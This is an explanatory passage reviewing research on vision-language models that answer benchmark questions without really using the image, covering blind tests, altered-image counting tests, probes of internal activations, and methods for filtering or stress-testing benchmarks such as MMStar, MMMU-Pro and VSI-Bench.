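The same weakness affects training data. Zhang and colleagues examined Video-R1-260K, a set of 263,071 questions about videos and images that researchers use for post-training (further training of an already capable model). GPT-5-mini answered 30.9% of them correctly from the text alone. A model trained on such questions earns rewards without using the video or image, much as earlier networks did on VQA v1.

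Their remedy, VidGround, is to discard those questions and train on the remaining 181,710. They used it to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B with reinforcement learning. The model produces a group of answers to each question, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The table shows average accuracy on the three benchmarks, in percent, by the number of frames the model received from each video. The last column covers only the questions GPT-5-mini could not answer from text.

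| Post-training data | 16 frames | 32 frames | 64 frames | 64 frames, questions that need the video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.6 | 56.1 | 57.2 | 46.3 |
| All questions | 52.0 | 53.9 | 53.3 | 42.9 |
| Only questions that need the video | 56.8 | 58.5 | 59.5 | 47.9 |

The paper's headline improvement of up to 6.2 points compares training on the filtered data with training on the full data at 64 frames. But training on the full data made the model worse than the original. VidGround improved on the original model's accuracy by 2.2 to 2.4 points overall and by 1.6 to 3.2 points on the questions that need the video. These gains are modest, but VidGround used less data, and accuracy kept rising with more frames.

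The improvement may not come entirely from better use of the video. Questions that GPT-5-mini can answer without the video are also likely to be easy, and in this kind of training the model learns nothing from a question if every answer in the group is correct, because none is above average. Filtering could therefore help just by removing easy questions. Training on a set of the same size and difficulty that includes questions answerable from text would separate the two effects.

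### Why models succeed without the image

A high blind score can come from chance, cues in the answer options, contamination or knowledge, and different controls help to separate these.

| Possible source | Control | Result that points to this source |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Compare with random guessing and with the best constant answer | The blind score is no higher |
| Cues in the options | Reorder the options, hide the question, or ask for an answer without options | The score falls when the order changes or the options are gone, or stays high without the question |
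| Contamination | Use a model older than the benchmark, or write new questions in the same way | The score falls |
| Knowledge | Apply all of these controls together | The score stays high |

The 3D-reasoning tests included a version of one task with a deliberate giveaway. The models had to choose an object's volume from five options listed in order of size, and the correct one was always in the middle. Gemma4-31B scored 78% with the images. Without them, it always picked the third option and scored 100%. When it had to state the volume without images or options, it scored zero. Reordering the options would have exposed this shortcut. Zhang and colleagues did this when checking their filter for training questions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same results 97% of the time, so position had little influence there.

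The content of the options can still help a model guess the answer. One question in the video training data asks where someone is pouring cooking oil, and the options are the sink, the floor, the counter and the wok. Only the wok makes sense. Reordering the options wouldn't change that, but removing them would make the question harder.

When GPT-5-mini sorted the questions it had answered correctly without seeing the video, it most often attributed its success on VideoMMMU and MMVU to outside knowledge. For instance, a model can answer "a rope" when asked what a person relies on while descending a cliff. Another category covers imagined video content, such as a correct guess that a cat is grooming itself, but this may just be knowledge of what cats usually do, plus some luck.

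Asadi and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro, given no images, scored higher on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM when the prompt named the benchmark. They suggest that the model had learned the benchmarks' patterns, partly from leaked test questions. That is plausible, but the model could also infer from the name "MicroVQA" that the missing images are from a microscope. Testing it with an invented benchmark name that gives the same hint would show whether it was responding to the actual benchmark.

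Contamination can't fully explain these blind scores. GPT-4o first came out in 2024, before VideoMMMU, yet it scored almost 29 points above chance on that benchmark without the videos. Unless OpenAI later updated the model with newer data, it could not have memorized the test. The HumanVQA items come from public benchmarks that the newest models could well have trained on, yet these models scored only slightly above 50% without the images. If they had memorized many of the answers, they should have done better. Contamination may matter more on other benchmarks, and a model can also memorize an answer that it recalls only when given the image.

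A model can benefit from patterns in a dataset even if it hasn't seen the test. Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model that can't process images, on 100,000 training questions from ReXVQA, a benchmark of four-option questions about chest X-rays. On the held-out test, it outscored every leading vision-language model in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Qwen2.5-3B came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so earlier exposure to the test is unlikely.

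Like the question-only network of 2015, this model was trained on the dataset's answers, while the people it beat had not studied them. The result shows that a model can score very well on ReXVQA without reading X-rays, but not that the leading models did so.

### Does a mirage differ from a guess?

Asadi and colleagues also tested GPT-5.1 with two prompts on the same questions, without images. One prompt didn't mention that the image was missing, while the other did and asked for a best guess. The model was less accurate with the second prompt on MicroVQA, MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro. On MMMU-Pro, its accuracy with that prompt was lower in 23 subjects, higher in five and the same in two.

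Asadi and colleagues infer that a model works differently when it acts as though an image is present, and that it then exploits hidden patterns in the benchmark. They acknowledge that this mechanism is an inference. The results do show that asking for a guess can underestimate how many questions a model can answer without the image. But the extra instruction to guess could also have changed how long the model reasoned or how willing it was to commit to an answer, so the difference in accuracy is weak evidence that the model works differently.

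In a follow-up, *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence inside the models and proposed two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from the text without forming any representation of an image. In the other, it builds false visual content internally and answers from that. If so, removing text cues from a benchmark would help only with the first kind.

Researchers gave two open models several paraphrases of each question, with and without the image. If the answer was the same both times and the wording was similar, they labeled the response to the real image mirage-like. If the model, without the image, said it couldn't answer, they labeled the response to the real image not mirage-like. They then trained simple classifiers called probes to predict the label from the model's internal activations when it was given the image. For the larger model, a 32-billion-parameter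 version of Qwen3, a linear probe on a single response was right 72% of the time on VQA-RAD and about 57% on two other benchmarks. Guessing would score 50%. Probes that compared two matched responses reached 96% on VQA-RAD and 76% to 79% on the others.

So the activations contain some information about the label, but the label is only indirect evidence of a mirage. A model may answer "yellow" without seeing a banana and give the same answer after correctly recognizing a yellow one. Ben-Levi and colleagues acknowledge that when the image is present, nobody can identify a mirage from the answer alone, and they present the two kinds as a hypothesis that still needs causal tests.

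### Reactions and remedies

Models do use images when they have them. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 55% on HumanVQA without the images and 94% with them, and Asadi and colleagues explicitly do not claim that models never use images. In *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, the AI critic Gary Marcus took the findings as a sign that many jobs requiring visual understanding, such as architecture and film editing, are probably safe until entirely new techniques arrive. The evidence doesn't support so broad a conclusion.

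Training can make models less likely to describe missing images. Ahmed and colleagues trained ten base models, first to distinguish the correct image for a question from incorrect ones, and then to decline when the image didn't support an answer. Before training, the models answered in 45% to 88% of cases where the image was blank or wrong. Afterwards they did so in 3% to 18%. The trained models never answered from blank images, and their remaining failures involved incorrect images of the same kind as the correct one, such as another patient's scan. However, they also declined some questions for which they had the correct image.

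Such training also changes what a blind test can measure. A model that always declines without an image would score zero, even on questions whose wording gives away the answer, but it could still rely on that wording when given an image.

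## When the image contradicts the expected answer, which do models follow?

An altered-image test changes a detail in the image so that the usual answer is wrong. It can show whether a model follows the image when it has one, which a blind test can't do because it removes the image. Suppose a picture shows a three-legged chicken and the question is "How many legs does this animal have?" A model without the image would probably guess "four". A model that recognizes the chicken and recalls how many legs chickens have will answer "two". Apart from lucky guesses, only a model that counts the legs in the picture will answer "three".

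A blind test can't detect the second of these failures, because recognizing the chicken requires the image. But a wrong answer on an altered image doesn't by itself prove that the model relied on the usual answer. The model must also have learned that answer and be able to detect the altered detail.

A picture of a normal chicken tests whether a model can give the usual answer, but not whether it can count legs, because it can answer "two" without counting. A better test of counting is to have the model count the same number of parts on an object that has no usual number. Researchers can also sort the wrong answers, since a model that relies on the usual number should give that number when the image shows a different one.

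### Adding a leg

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, made altered images of familiar things and asked five leading models of early 2025 counting questions about them. They used image generators to add a leg to 91 kinds of animal and to change logos on cars and shoes, and they used code to draw altered flags and boards. People checked the generated images and rejected unclear ones. The questions were neutral, such as "Count the legs of this animal."

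On the unaltered versions, every model answered all the questions correctly. The table shows mean accuracy on the test images.

| Subject | Change | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | One leg added | 2.12% |
| Logos | Points, circles, stripes or curves changed | 6.13% |
| Flags | One star or stripe added or removed | 9.25% |
| Chess pieces | One piece removed or replaced | 26.25% |
| Game boards | One row or column added or removed | 2.26% |
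| Optical illusions | Altered in half of the images, so that the answer reverses | 50.87% |
| Patterned grids | One cell breaks the pattern | 22.44% |
| Mean | | 17.05% |

The models gave the usual answer 75.70% of the time. That is a share of all answers, of which about 83% were wrong, so more than four-fifths of the errors matched the usual answer. (The exact share is unclear because half of the illusions are unaltered, and the usual answer is correct for those.)

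The models did little better when they only had to reject the usual answer. They correctly answered yes-or-no questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" for 25.11% of the altered images, well below the 50% expected from random guessing.

Some of these images are hard to judge. People working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96%, and an extra row on a Go board is much less obvious than an extra leg on a bird. But Vo and colleagues have evidence that the legs were visible to the models. A simple classifier trained on the output of the models' image encoders, the parts that process the picture, reached 95.26% on the leg-counting task, so the information was available at least to a classifier trained to find it.

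Removing the background raised mean accuracy from 17.05% to 38.14% and cut the share of answers that matched the usual one from 75.70% to 35.12%. Only about half of the answers that stopped matching became correct, and the rest were wrong in other ways. With fewer cues to the familiar object, the models often counted wrong, so the prior had masked some weakness in counting.

### Newer models and a cleaner test

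*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tests only parts whose number is well known and usually small, such as a rabbit's ears. The two images in each of its 554 pairs differ only in that number. For each image, 25 people chose among four options, and the majority was right on 98.9% of the normal images and 97.5% of the altered ones. An individual would probably do somewhat worse than a majority, but the task is clearly easy for people.

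The 16 models averaged 91.6% accuracy on normal images and 49.5% on altered ones. They gave the usual count for 39.1% of the altered images and another wrong count for 11.4%, so 77% of the errors matched the usual count. Each question had three wrong options, so random errors would match it a third of the time. When the models had to supply a number themselves, about 74% of errors still matched the usual count.

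Accuracy on normal images was a poor predictor of accuracy on altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on normal images, at 96.9%, but got 47.5% on altered ones. Gemma-4-31B, an open model, scored highest on altered images, at 64.6%. These runs had reasoning switched off. Switching it on for four open models raised their average by only 3.8 points.

The expectation seems to come from recognizing the object in the picture. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, while blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by 4.3 points. This bias is broader than the language prior VQA researchers first defined, which depends on the question alone.

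As with the bananas, the usual answer can be more likely to be right when a model's vision is imperfect. If the unusual sight is rare enough, this is true even when the model's vision is good. Suppose one dog picture in 10,000 shows five legs, and a model reads "five" from 95% of those pictures and, by mistake, from 1% of pictures of ordinary dogs. When it reads "five", the dog is still about 100 times as likely to have four legs as five (0.01 × 0.9999 against 0.95 × 0.0001). In an altered-image test, however, five-legged dogs are common. If the model knew that half of the dogs had five legs, the same reading would mean that five legs were 95 times as likely as four.

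Alzahrani and colleagues warned the models that some images were digitally altered and told them to count only what they saw. Mean accuracy rose by just 4.3 points, to 53.8%. So reasonable doubt about unusual images explains little of the failure, unless the models made poor use of the warning or read the images much less reliably than in this example.

Alzahrani and colleagues conclude that the models have the visual evidence but underuse it. In two models they examined, attention to the counted parts was higher when the answer was correct. Increasing attention to those parts raised accuracy by only 3.3 points on average, even with the best of 12 settings chosen for each model. This supports their conclusion for some of the errors, but most errors remained.

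In *Seeing What Is Actually There*, Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026) found similar drops with a wider range of alterations. GPT-5 fell from 78.3% on original images to 46.7% on altered ones, and Claude Sonnet 4 from 70.7% to 46.6%. Their prompts drew attention to the usual answer before asking the question, which makes the test harder. Crops or enlarged views of the altered part helped these two models but made little difference or did harm for several open models, so the open models' errors can't all have come from details being too small.

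### When the question suggests the answer

The ViLP benchmark relies more directly on the wording of the question to suggest an answer. In *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 questions and made three images for each. One image matches the suggested answer, and the other two require different answers. For "What's the tall animal with the longest neck shown?", the suggested answer is "giraffe", but the other two images show an elephant and a camel with very long necks.

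In one version, a factual statement suggesting the usual answer comes before the question. The table shows accuracy in percent. "Usual" refers to the images that fit the suggested answer, and "unusual" refers to the other two images.

| | Usual, with the fact | Unusual, with the fact | Unusual, without the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99.67 | 98.33 | 98.67 |
| GPT-4o, text only | 92.33 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
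| GPT-4o | 91.00 | 66.17 | 56.00 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.33 | 70.00 | 59.33 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 81.00 | 35.33 | 41.50 |

In the text-only control, GPT-4o could give the usual answers but almost never gave the unusual ones. It scored slightly higher on the usual images without seeing them than with them, so those images reveal little about whether a model uses the picture. On the unusual images, nearly all of its 66.17% score must have come from using the picture.

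Luo and colleagues expected the added fact to mislead the models. It misled LLaVA-1.5-13B, but GPT-4o's score rose ten points. The researchers suggest that the fact clarified what the question was about, so a prompt that strengthens the prior can also help a model look for the right thing.

ViLP's scores measure how often a model answers correctly, but not whether its wrong answers on unusual images are the usual answer or other mistakes. The 25-point gap between GPT-4o's scores on usual and unusual images therefore can't be attributed entirely to the language prior. Unusual subjects, such as an elephant with a giraffe's neck, may also be harder to name.

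One approach trains models to assign the correct answer a higher probability with the original image than with a blurred, pixelated or edited copy. This raised a smaller LLaVA model's score on unusual images from 29.67% to 34.17%, but most of the errors remained.

### Scoring images in pairs

Two benchmarks from 2024 revived the pair accuracy used with VQA v2. In NaturalBench, each item has two photographs and two questions, and each question has a different answer for each photograph. A model can earn credit for a single correct answer, for answering one question correctly on both photographs, for answering both questions correctly on one photograph, or for getting all four combinations right.

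Luo and colleagues report NaturalBench scores for the smaller LLaVA model:

| What must be right | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Coin tossing |
|---|---|---|
| A single answer | 67.3% | 50% |
| One question on both images | 37.7% | 25% |
| Both questions about one image | 43.8% | 25% |
| All four combinations | 12.7% | 6.25% |

Two-thirds of the model's answers were right, but it got every answer right for only about one item in eight. The photographs are natural and neither answer has to be unusual, so this score measures whether a model can tell two images apart, not whether a prior caused its mistakes.

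HallusionBench includes hand-edited images and yes/no questions, and its stricter score requires a model to answer a question correctly for every version of the image. Vo and colleagues cite a score of 31.4% for GPT-4V. They object that earlier tests of this kind often included a biased statement in the question, such as "Is the mouse smaller than the cat?" when the picture shows a smaller cat. A wrong answer could then come from the wording as much as from the picture, so they used neutral counting questions.

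### Signs inside the model

With an ordinary photograph, you can't tell from the answer alone whether a model used the image or the prior, so Ben-Levi and colleagues probed internal activations for signs of a mirage. They also tested whether the wording of the responses alone could predict their labels. For Qwen3-VL-32B, a text classifier scored about 12 or 13 points below the linear probe on VQA-RAD and MedXpertQA, but only three points below on MMMU-Pro. The activations therefore contained some information that the wording didn't, but very little on MMMU-Pro.

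The main weakness is the label. A response to the real image is labeled not mirage-like because the model declined to answer when it had no image. Two responses could use the same photograph equally well but get different labels if one wording of the question made the model decline when the image was missing.

This also makes the highest scores, such as 96% on VQA-RAD, less impressive. Those probes received the difference between the activations with and without the image. The activations without the image include those from the model's refusal to answer, so the probes may only have detected the refusal. The researchers also tried two other labeling schemes but kept this one because the probes were much more accurate with it.

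Altered images could provide a better label, because a model that says a three-legged chicken has two legs contradicts the picture. Researchers could then change the activations that a probe relies on and check whether the model's answer changes to "three".

### When irrelevant text changes the answer

In the altered-image tests, wrong answers come mostly from what the model already knows. Text supplied with the image can also cause errors. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Moground*, use the term "modality distraction" for cases where a model answers correctly from the image alone but fails when an irrelevant caption is added. An irrelevant image can likewise make a model fail a question it answers correctly from text alone.

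Measuring which source a model follows requires questions whose answer is in only the image or only the caption. One question asks for the color of a flag on a ship's mast, while the caption describes scenes from Greek mythology without mentioning the flag. A separate model answered each candidate question with the image, with the caption, and with both. Zhou and colleagues kept an image question only if that model was right with the image and with both, but wrong with the caption alone. This filter and the equivalent one for text questions removed 74.5% of the candidates.

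Seven open models answered four-option questions. InternVL3-8B answered 88% of the image questions correctly from the image alone, and adding an irrelevant caption made it lose 3.4% of those correct answers. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 46% correctly and lost 13.6% of those. Across models and types of image, distraction was lower where accuracy from the relevant source was higher, with a correlation of −0.90.

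Zhou and colleagues suggest that irrelevant text reduces a model's confidence in an answer it already has. Lucky guesses may explain part of the pattern. With four options, a model that knows 28% of the answers and guesses the rest scores 46%, so about 39% of its correct answers are guesses. For a model that scores 88%, the figure is under 5%. Guesses are presumably easier to change than answers the model can read from the image.

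The captions' content mattered, since other text of the same length was less distracting. But the effect was small for the better models, and text was not always more distracting than images. On a harder set of questions, four of the seven models were disturbed more by irrelevant images when answering from text than by irrelevant captions when answering from images. Only two models clearly showed the opposite pattern.

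### Following the prior or failing to see

A model can also answer wrongly because it misread the picture. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) measures how strongly the question text influences an answer, and describes language-prior bias as one of several failures, even on questions designed to contradict the prior.

The errors that Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) collected in *Humanity's First Exam* suggest that, on simple questions, models misperceive the image more often than they default to the expected answer. They wrote 544 prompts that people find easy, 316 of them with images, and tested 18 models. Visual perception errors made up 73% of the wrong answers. The largest groups were misjudged positions, directions or paths, at 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounted objects, at 23%. Models answered the familiar version of a question in only 8% of the wrong answers,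 a figure that also covers text riddles and questions with false premises.

These percentages don't conflict with the 77% in *CounterCount*. Every altered image in *CounterCount* contradicts a usual count, while most questions in *Humanity's First Exam* have no usual answer to follow. The percentages depend on the questions each team chose, so they don't measure how common either failure is in everyday use.

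The error labels are also approximate. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the models tested, assigned each error a main cause based on one failed response. A second model, Gemini 4 Carbon, chose the same cause in 84% of cases and attributed 72% of the errors to perception. But a response doesn't show whether the expected answer caused a model to misread the picture.

Of the 303 counting errors, 173 were off by one or had a single wrong element. Such errors make it harder to interpret the test in which Vo and colleagues added one leg to each animal. A model that answers "four" for a five-legged dog may have recalled the usual number or missed one leg.

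Removing parts helps to separate these explanations, because a model that misses a leg on a three-legged dog should answer "two", not "four". In *CounterCount*, models gave the usual count for 64% to 67% of images with parts removed, compared with 22% to 36% of those with parts added. A tendency to undercount can't explain the errors on images with parts removed. The models may sometimes have treated the missing part as hidden from view, but they would still have been relying on what is usual rather than on what the image showed.

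More reasoning improves perception only slightly. When Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its score fell by 42.4 points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but only 3.1 points on vision tasks. This score counts a group of four similar prompts as solved only if the model answers each one correctly four times.

By that measure, the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, solved 90.2% of the vision groups, while Claude Fable 5.2 solved 62.4%. The altered-image results above come from older or smaller models, so GPT-6.2 Astra may miss changes such as a third leg less often than those results suggest.

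## How can a benchmark be checked for questions that do not need the image?

Altered images test how a model uses a picture, but a benchmark's creators also need to test the questions, ideally before releasing them. The usual method is blind filtering, in which they give several models the questions without the images and drop any question the models answer correctly. This removes many questions that don't need the image, but also some that the models got right by luck. The remaining answers can be predictable in new ways, and training a text-only model on part of the test can reveal some of these patterns.

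### Dropping what text-only models can answer

*Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* introduced MMStar, an early filtered benchmark, in 2024. Eight language models answered 22,401 questions from six older benchmarks without the images, and only the questions that at most two models got right were kept. Three experts then chose 1,500 of the remaining 11,607 questions by hand.

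On the finished benchmark, none of 22 language models scored above 26.4%, close to the 24.6% expected from random guessing. Low scores were almost guaranteed for the eight models used to filter the questions, because at most two of them had answered each remaining question correctly. Their average could not exceed 25% unless their answers changed. The other 14 models provide better evidence, although they all have 13 billion parameters or fewer and may store less knowledge.

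MMStar's creators also proposed a measure of contamination, called multi-modal leakage. It compares a vision-language model without images to the language model it was built from:

leakage = max(0, blind score − score of the original language model)

Leakage is meant to measure the accuracy a model gains from test questions in its later training data, but it can also rise when a model learns to always pick an option. This seems to have happened with Monkey-Chat. Without images, it scored 24.8% on MMStar, which is what guessing would give. Its leakage was 17.6 points only because its original language model scored 7.2%, far below chance, probably by refusing to answer or not naming an option.

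*MMMU-Pro* (Yue, Zheng et al., 2024) filtered the college-level questions of MMMU. Four language models answered each question ten times without the image, and had to give an answer even if they replied that they couldn't see it. The researchers dropped a question if at least three of the models each got it right more than five times. One question asks for the labels of the five stages of a viral infection in a figure. A text-only model wrote that it could not see the image, then correctly picked the option that lists the stages in their usual order.

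The filter still left questions whose options contained hints, so experts used GPT-4o to help raise the number of options from four to ten. This lowered GPT-4o's score with images from 64.7% to 54.0%. Yue and colleagues also made a version in which the whole question appears inside a screenshot or photograph. A model must see this image to answer, but it may need it only to read the question. If it knows the stages of the infection, it can still ignore the figure.

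*DatBench* applied blind filtering to 33 datasets, using 27 vision-language models with about 1 to 10 billion parameters. The filter removed 254,146 of 471,120 questions, or 54%. Some of these questions were about common knowledge, such as the number of stages in a mosquito's development, and some were about typical appearances, such as the color of a toilet. Others stated the whole problem in the text, such as one that asks how many times someone writes the digit 2 when writing the numbers from 1 to 30.

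In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) had five models from different companies answer 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks, eight times each, without the image. The models' average accuracy was 66.7% on AI2D, which asks about school science diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU. If every question had four options, correcting for guessing would mean the models could work out about 56% of the answers on AI2D and 35% on MMMU. The researchers dropped questions with an average accuracy above 50%, or above 80% for yes/no questions, which removed 40.7% of the total.

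### How many good questions does luck remove?

A filter can remove a question that needs the image because models guessed the answer by luck. How often this happens depends on the filter's rule. The table shows the probability for a four-option question if every model guesses independently and at random.

| Benchmark | Answers without the image | Rule for dropping the question | Chance of dropping it by luck |
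|---|---|---|---|
| MMStar | One from each of 8 models | At least 3 models are right | 32% |
| MMMU-Pro | Ten from each of 4 models | At least 3 models are right more than five times | 0.003% |
| DatBench | One from each of 27 models | More than 6 models are right | 53% |
| MMGist | Eight from each of 5 models | Average accuracy is above 50% | 0.02% |

DatBench's threshold of six is about a quarter of 27, which is close to what random guessing would produce on the average question. For some datasets, DatBench also rotates the order of the options and gives credit only if a model is right every time. If the blind runs also used this rule, luck would affect the results on those datasets much less.

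Some real models refuse to answer, and a model that has settled on a guess tends to repeat it, so eight answers from one model are less informative than answers from eight models. If every model always repeated its first guess, lucky guesses would lead to the removal of about 5% of four-option questions under MMMU-Pro's rule and 10% under MMGist's. Both percentages are still much lower than those for MMStar and DatBench.

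For datasets with open answers, DatBench drops a question if at least one of 27 models gets it right without the image. This is reasonable when a model is unlikely to guess the exact answer. But DatBench also applies the rule to VQA v2, where at least one of the 27 models is almost certain to get any yes/no question right by luck. VQA v2 supplies 97% of the questions in DatBench's "general" category, so the filter's 72% removal rate there overstates the share of questions a model could reliably answer from the text.

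A strict rule for removing questions is more likely to keep some that a model can answer without the image. If one of five models always answers a question correctly without the image and the other four never do, the average accuracy is 20%, so the question stays in the benchmark under MMGist's rule. The cleaning method of Asadi and colleagues avoids this by removing every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image, but it also removes many more questions that a model answered correctly by luck.

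### What a filter loses

A filter removes only the questions that its models can answer without the image. In MMStar's tests, the best of 22 language models answered 42.9% of MMMU's questions correctly without images. Two years later, the five models used for MMGist averaged 51.2%, though most were the smaller versions in their families. MMMU-Pro had removed the questions that language models could answer in 2024, but Gemini 2.5 Pro later answered 49.6% of the four-option version correctly without images. The filter has to be rerun as models improve, and each rerun makes new scores harder to compare with old ones.

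Filtering can also skew the remaining answers. If the benchmark contains the 90 yellow and 10 green bananas from the earlier example, and every text-only model answers "yellow", the filter leaves only the green bananas. The same models now score zero, so the benchmark appears to require the image, but a model that always answers "green" would score 100% without it. The image added 0.47 bits of information about the answer before filtering and adds none afterward.

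If a filter removes questions with typical answers and keeps the exceptions, the remaining benchmark can resemble VQA-CP, where guessing against the usual answer was a good strategy.

Filtering may matter less for comparing models than these problems suggest. After their blind filter, Yuan and colleagues applied two more, which removed questions that nearly every model answered correctly and questions that were faulty. The three filters lowered the average score of 27 models by 20.3 points but barely changed their ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.98. Models used in the blind filter did not consistently lose places. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell four places, while Doubao-Seed-2.0-Mini rose two.

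### Training on the test set

An ordinary blind run would not reveal the problem with the green bananas, because an untrained model has no reason to answer "green". Brown and colleagues propose a check that would. They call it a test-set stress test, and it works like this:

1. Divide the test questions at random into five parts.
2. Train a text-only model on four parts, giving it the questions, any answer options and the correct answers.
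3. Score it on the fifth part, which it hasn't trained on.
4. Repeat this with each part in turn, so that every question gets a score, and average the scores.
5. Subtract the score of the same model without this training.

With the ten green bananas, the model would train on eight, learn that the answer is "green", and get the other two right. Its score would rise from 0% to 100%.

Brown and colleagues used Qwen2-7B, a language model that can't process images. For multiple-choice questions, the score is the probability the model gives the correct option. For questions with numerical answers, the score depends on how close the model's number is to the correct one. The procedure took about 36 minutes on one GPU for the 5,130 questions of VSI-Bench, the benchmark of questions about indoor videos. The table shows the results in percent, with GPT-4o's blind accuracy on multiple-choice questions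 for context.

| Benchmark | Qwen2-7B, untrained | Qwen2-7B, trained | Gain, in points | GPT-4o, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 | 34.0 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 | 44.8 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 | 46.6 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 | 52.3 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 | not tested |

The untrained score measures how well the model can answer from prior knowledge or by guessing, and the gain from training measures what it learns from the other test questions. On MMMU, where success without the image seems to come mostly from knowledge, training on the rest of the test didn't help, since knowing the answer to an economics question does little to answer a chemistry question.

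Testing an untrained model without the image can miss patterns that a model could learn through training. On VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions, the untrained model scored 25.5%, about the same as on MMStar, but training added 13.6 points on those questions and only 5.4 on MMStar. Programs generated most of VSI-Bench's questions from templates, and such questions repeat the same objects and answers often enough for a model to learn the pattern.

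Brown and colleagues exposed one of these patterns with a simpler text-only program, a random forest, which combines many decision trees. They trained it on features such as the name of the object. For questions about an object's size, it relied almost entirely on the average size of that kind of object in the training data and scored 61.4%, compared with 29.9% for a baseline that uses only the frequency of answers. The average is nearly always a good answer for dishwashers, which averaged 90 centimeters with a standard deviation of about 3, but it is often far off for ceiling lights, which averaged 72 centimeters with a standard deviation of 56.

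Models can learn these patterns without seeing the test. Brown and colleagues trained LLaVA-Video-7B, a video model, on 10,000 questions generated from other rooms with VSI-Bench's templates. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the videos and by 18.8 points without them. Someone who saw only the scores with the videos could easily conclude that the model had become much better at understanding space.

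A small gain on the stress test doesn't prove that there is nothing to learn, because a stronger model might find more. The near-zero result on MMMU also depends on the scoring. When Brown and colleagues counted how often the model's top answer was correct, instead of using probabilities, training added 5.4 points. Some of the difference between the MMMU and VSI-Bench results may also come from the amount of training data. The MMMU set had 847 multiple-choice questions, so each round of training used fewer than 700 examples, compared with about 4,100 for VSI-Bench.

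Dividing the questions at random can also exaggerate the gain, because questions about the same scene may share clues. Keeping all the questions about a scene in the same part lowered the gain on VSI-Bench only slightly, to 17.0 points. It lowered the random forest's score more, from 43.0% to 38.8%.

### Pruning VSI-Bench

The stress test also scores each question by how easily the trained model could answer it from text. Brown and colleagues use these scores in a procedure called iterative bias pruning, which removes a batch of the highest-scoring questions, reruns the stress test on the rest, and repeats. Each round needs new scores because removing questions changes which answers are common among the rest. For example, once the questions about yellow bananas are removed, "green" becomes the predictable answer for the remaining banana questions.

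To make VSI-Bench-Debiased, the pruned version they released, they wrote separate rules for each type of question instead of using this procedure. These were based on statistics such as how close an object's size is to the average for its kind. The rules removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions, or 54%. The table shows the effect on LLaVA-Video-7B after it was trained on the 10,000 similar questions.

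| | Questions | Blind score | Sighted score | Vision gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 5,130 | 44.7% | 57.1% | 12.4 |
| VSI-Bench-Debiased | 2,362 | 32.0% | 48.7% | 16.7 |

The automatic procedure removed 54% of the questions and raised the vision gain to between 14.1 and 14.7 points. Removing the same number at random left the gain at 12.4 points on average, so the increase depends on which questions are removed.

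From the scores in the table, the model must have averaged about 55.5% on the removed questions without the videos and 64.3% with them. The videos therefore improved its score even on those questions by nearly nine points, and the pruned benchmark no longer measures that improvement.

Pruning raised the vision gain for some models but not others. The gain rose from 19.2 to 26.0 points for Cambrian-S, a video model designed for spatial reasoning, but fell by half a point for LLaVA-OneVision-7B. The two models with large increases had the highest blind scores on the full benchmark. This makes sense because removing questions that follow the patterns should have little effect on the blind score of a model that has not learned them.

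The rules also changed the mix of questions. VSI-Bench has easy, medium and hard questions about the direction of one object from another. The rules removed 324 of the 378 medium questions but only 5 of the 217 easy ones, so the easy ones grew from 4% to 9% of the benchmark. An overall score on the pruned version therefore measures a different combination of skills, and Brown and colleagues recommend using it as a separate test, not as a replacement. The new mix doesn't explain the whole increase in vision gain. When the automatic procedure removed the same share of every question type, the gain still rose to 14.1 points, compared with 12.2 for random removal.

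When the researchers replaced the text-only model Qwen2-7B with LLaMA-3-8B, only about 60% of the 1,000 most suspicious questions were the same. They did not repeat the stress test on the pruned version, so it may contain new patterns. On MMMU, where the text-only model had learned little in the stress test, removing the 100 most suspicious questions changed the vision gain about as much as removing 100 at random.

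### Unanswerable questions that give themselves away

Some datasets include questions that can't be answered from the image, to test whether a model will decline to answer. If the wording alone shows which questions these are, a model could decline at the right times without checking the image.

In *From Knowing to Abstaining*, He and Chen (2026) tested four such datasets for this. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B either the image alone or the question and any answer options without the image, and recorded its internal activations. They trained a small classifier on those activations to predict whether the question was answerable, and tested it on examples it had not trained on. The table shows its accuracy in percent.

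| Dataset | From the question alone | From the image alone |
|---|---|---|
| MM-UPD | 90.17 | 54.37 |
| TUBench | 68.71 | 60.88 |
| UNK-VQA | 54.04 | 52.59 |
| VAD-R | 48.22 | 47.56 |

The text was enough to identify most of the unanswerable questions in MM-UPD, and the image was enough to identify some of those in TUBench. TUBench made questions about tables unanswerable by blanking out cells, and on one type of question the classifier was over 99% accurate from the image alone. An accuracy of 50% is the right baseline only if half of the questions are unanswerable, as in VAD-R. Otherwise, always predicting the more common kind would do better than 50%.

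He and Chen built VAD-R to avoid these cues. They generated 30,386 candidate questions about unedited photographs, trained a classifier to predict from the question alone which ones were answerable, and kept the 8,357 on which it did worst. Another model then checked the 4,066 supposedly unanswerable questions against the photographs and confirmed only 926. Adding an equal number of answerable questions brought the dataset to 1,852.

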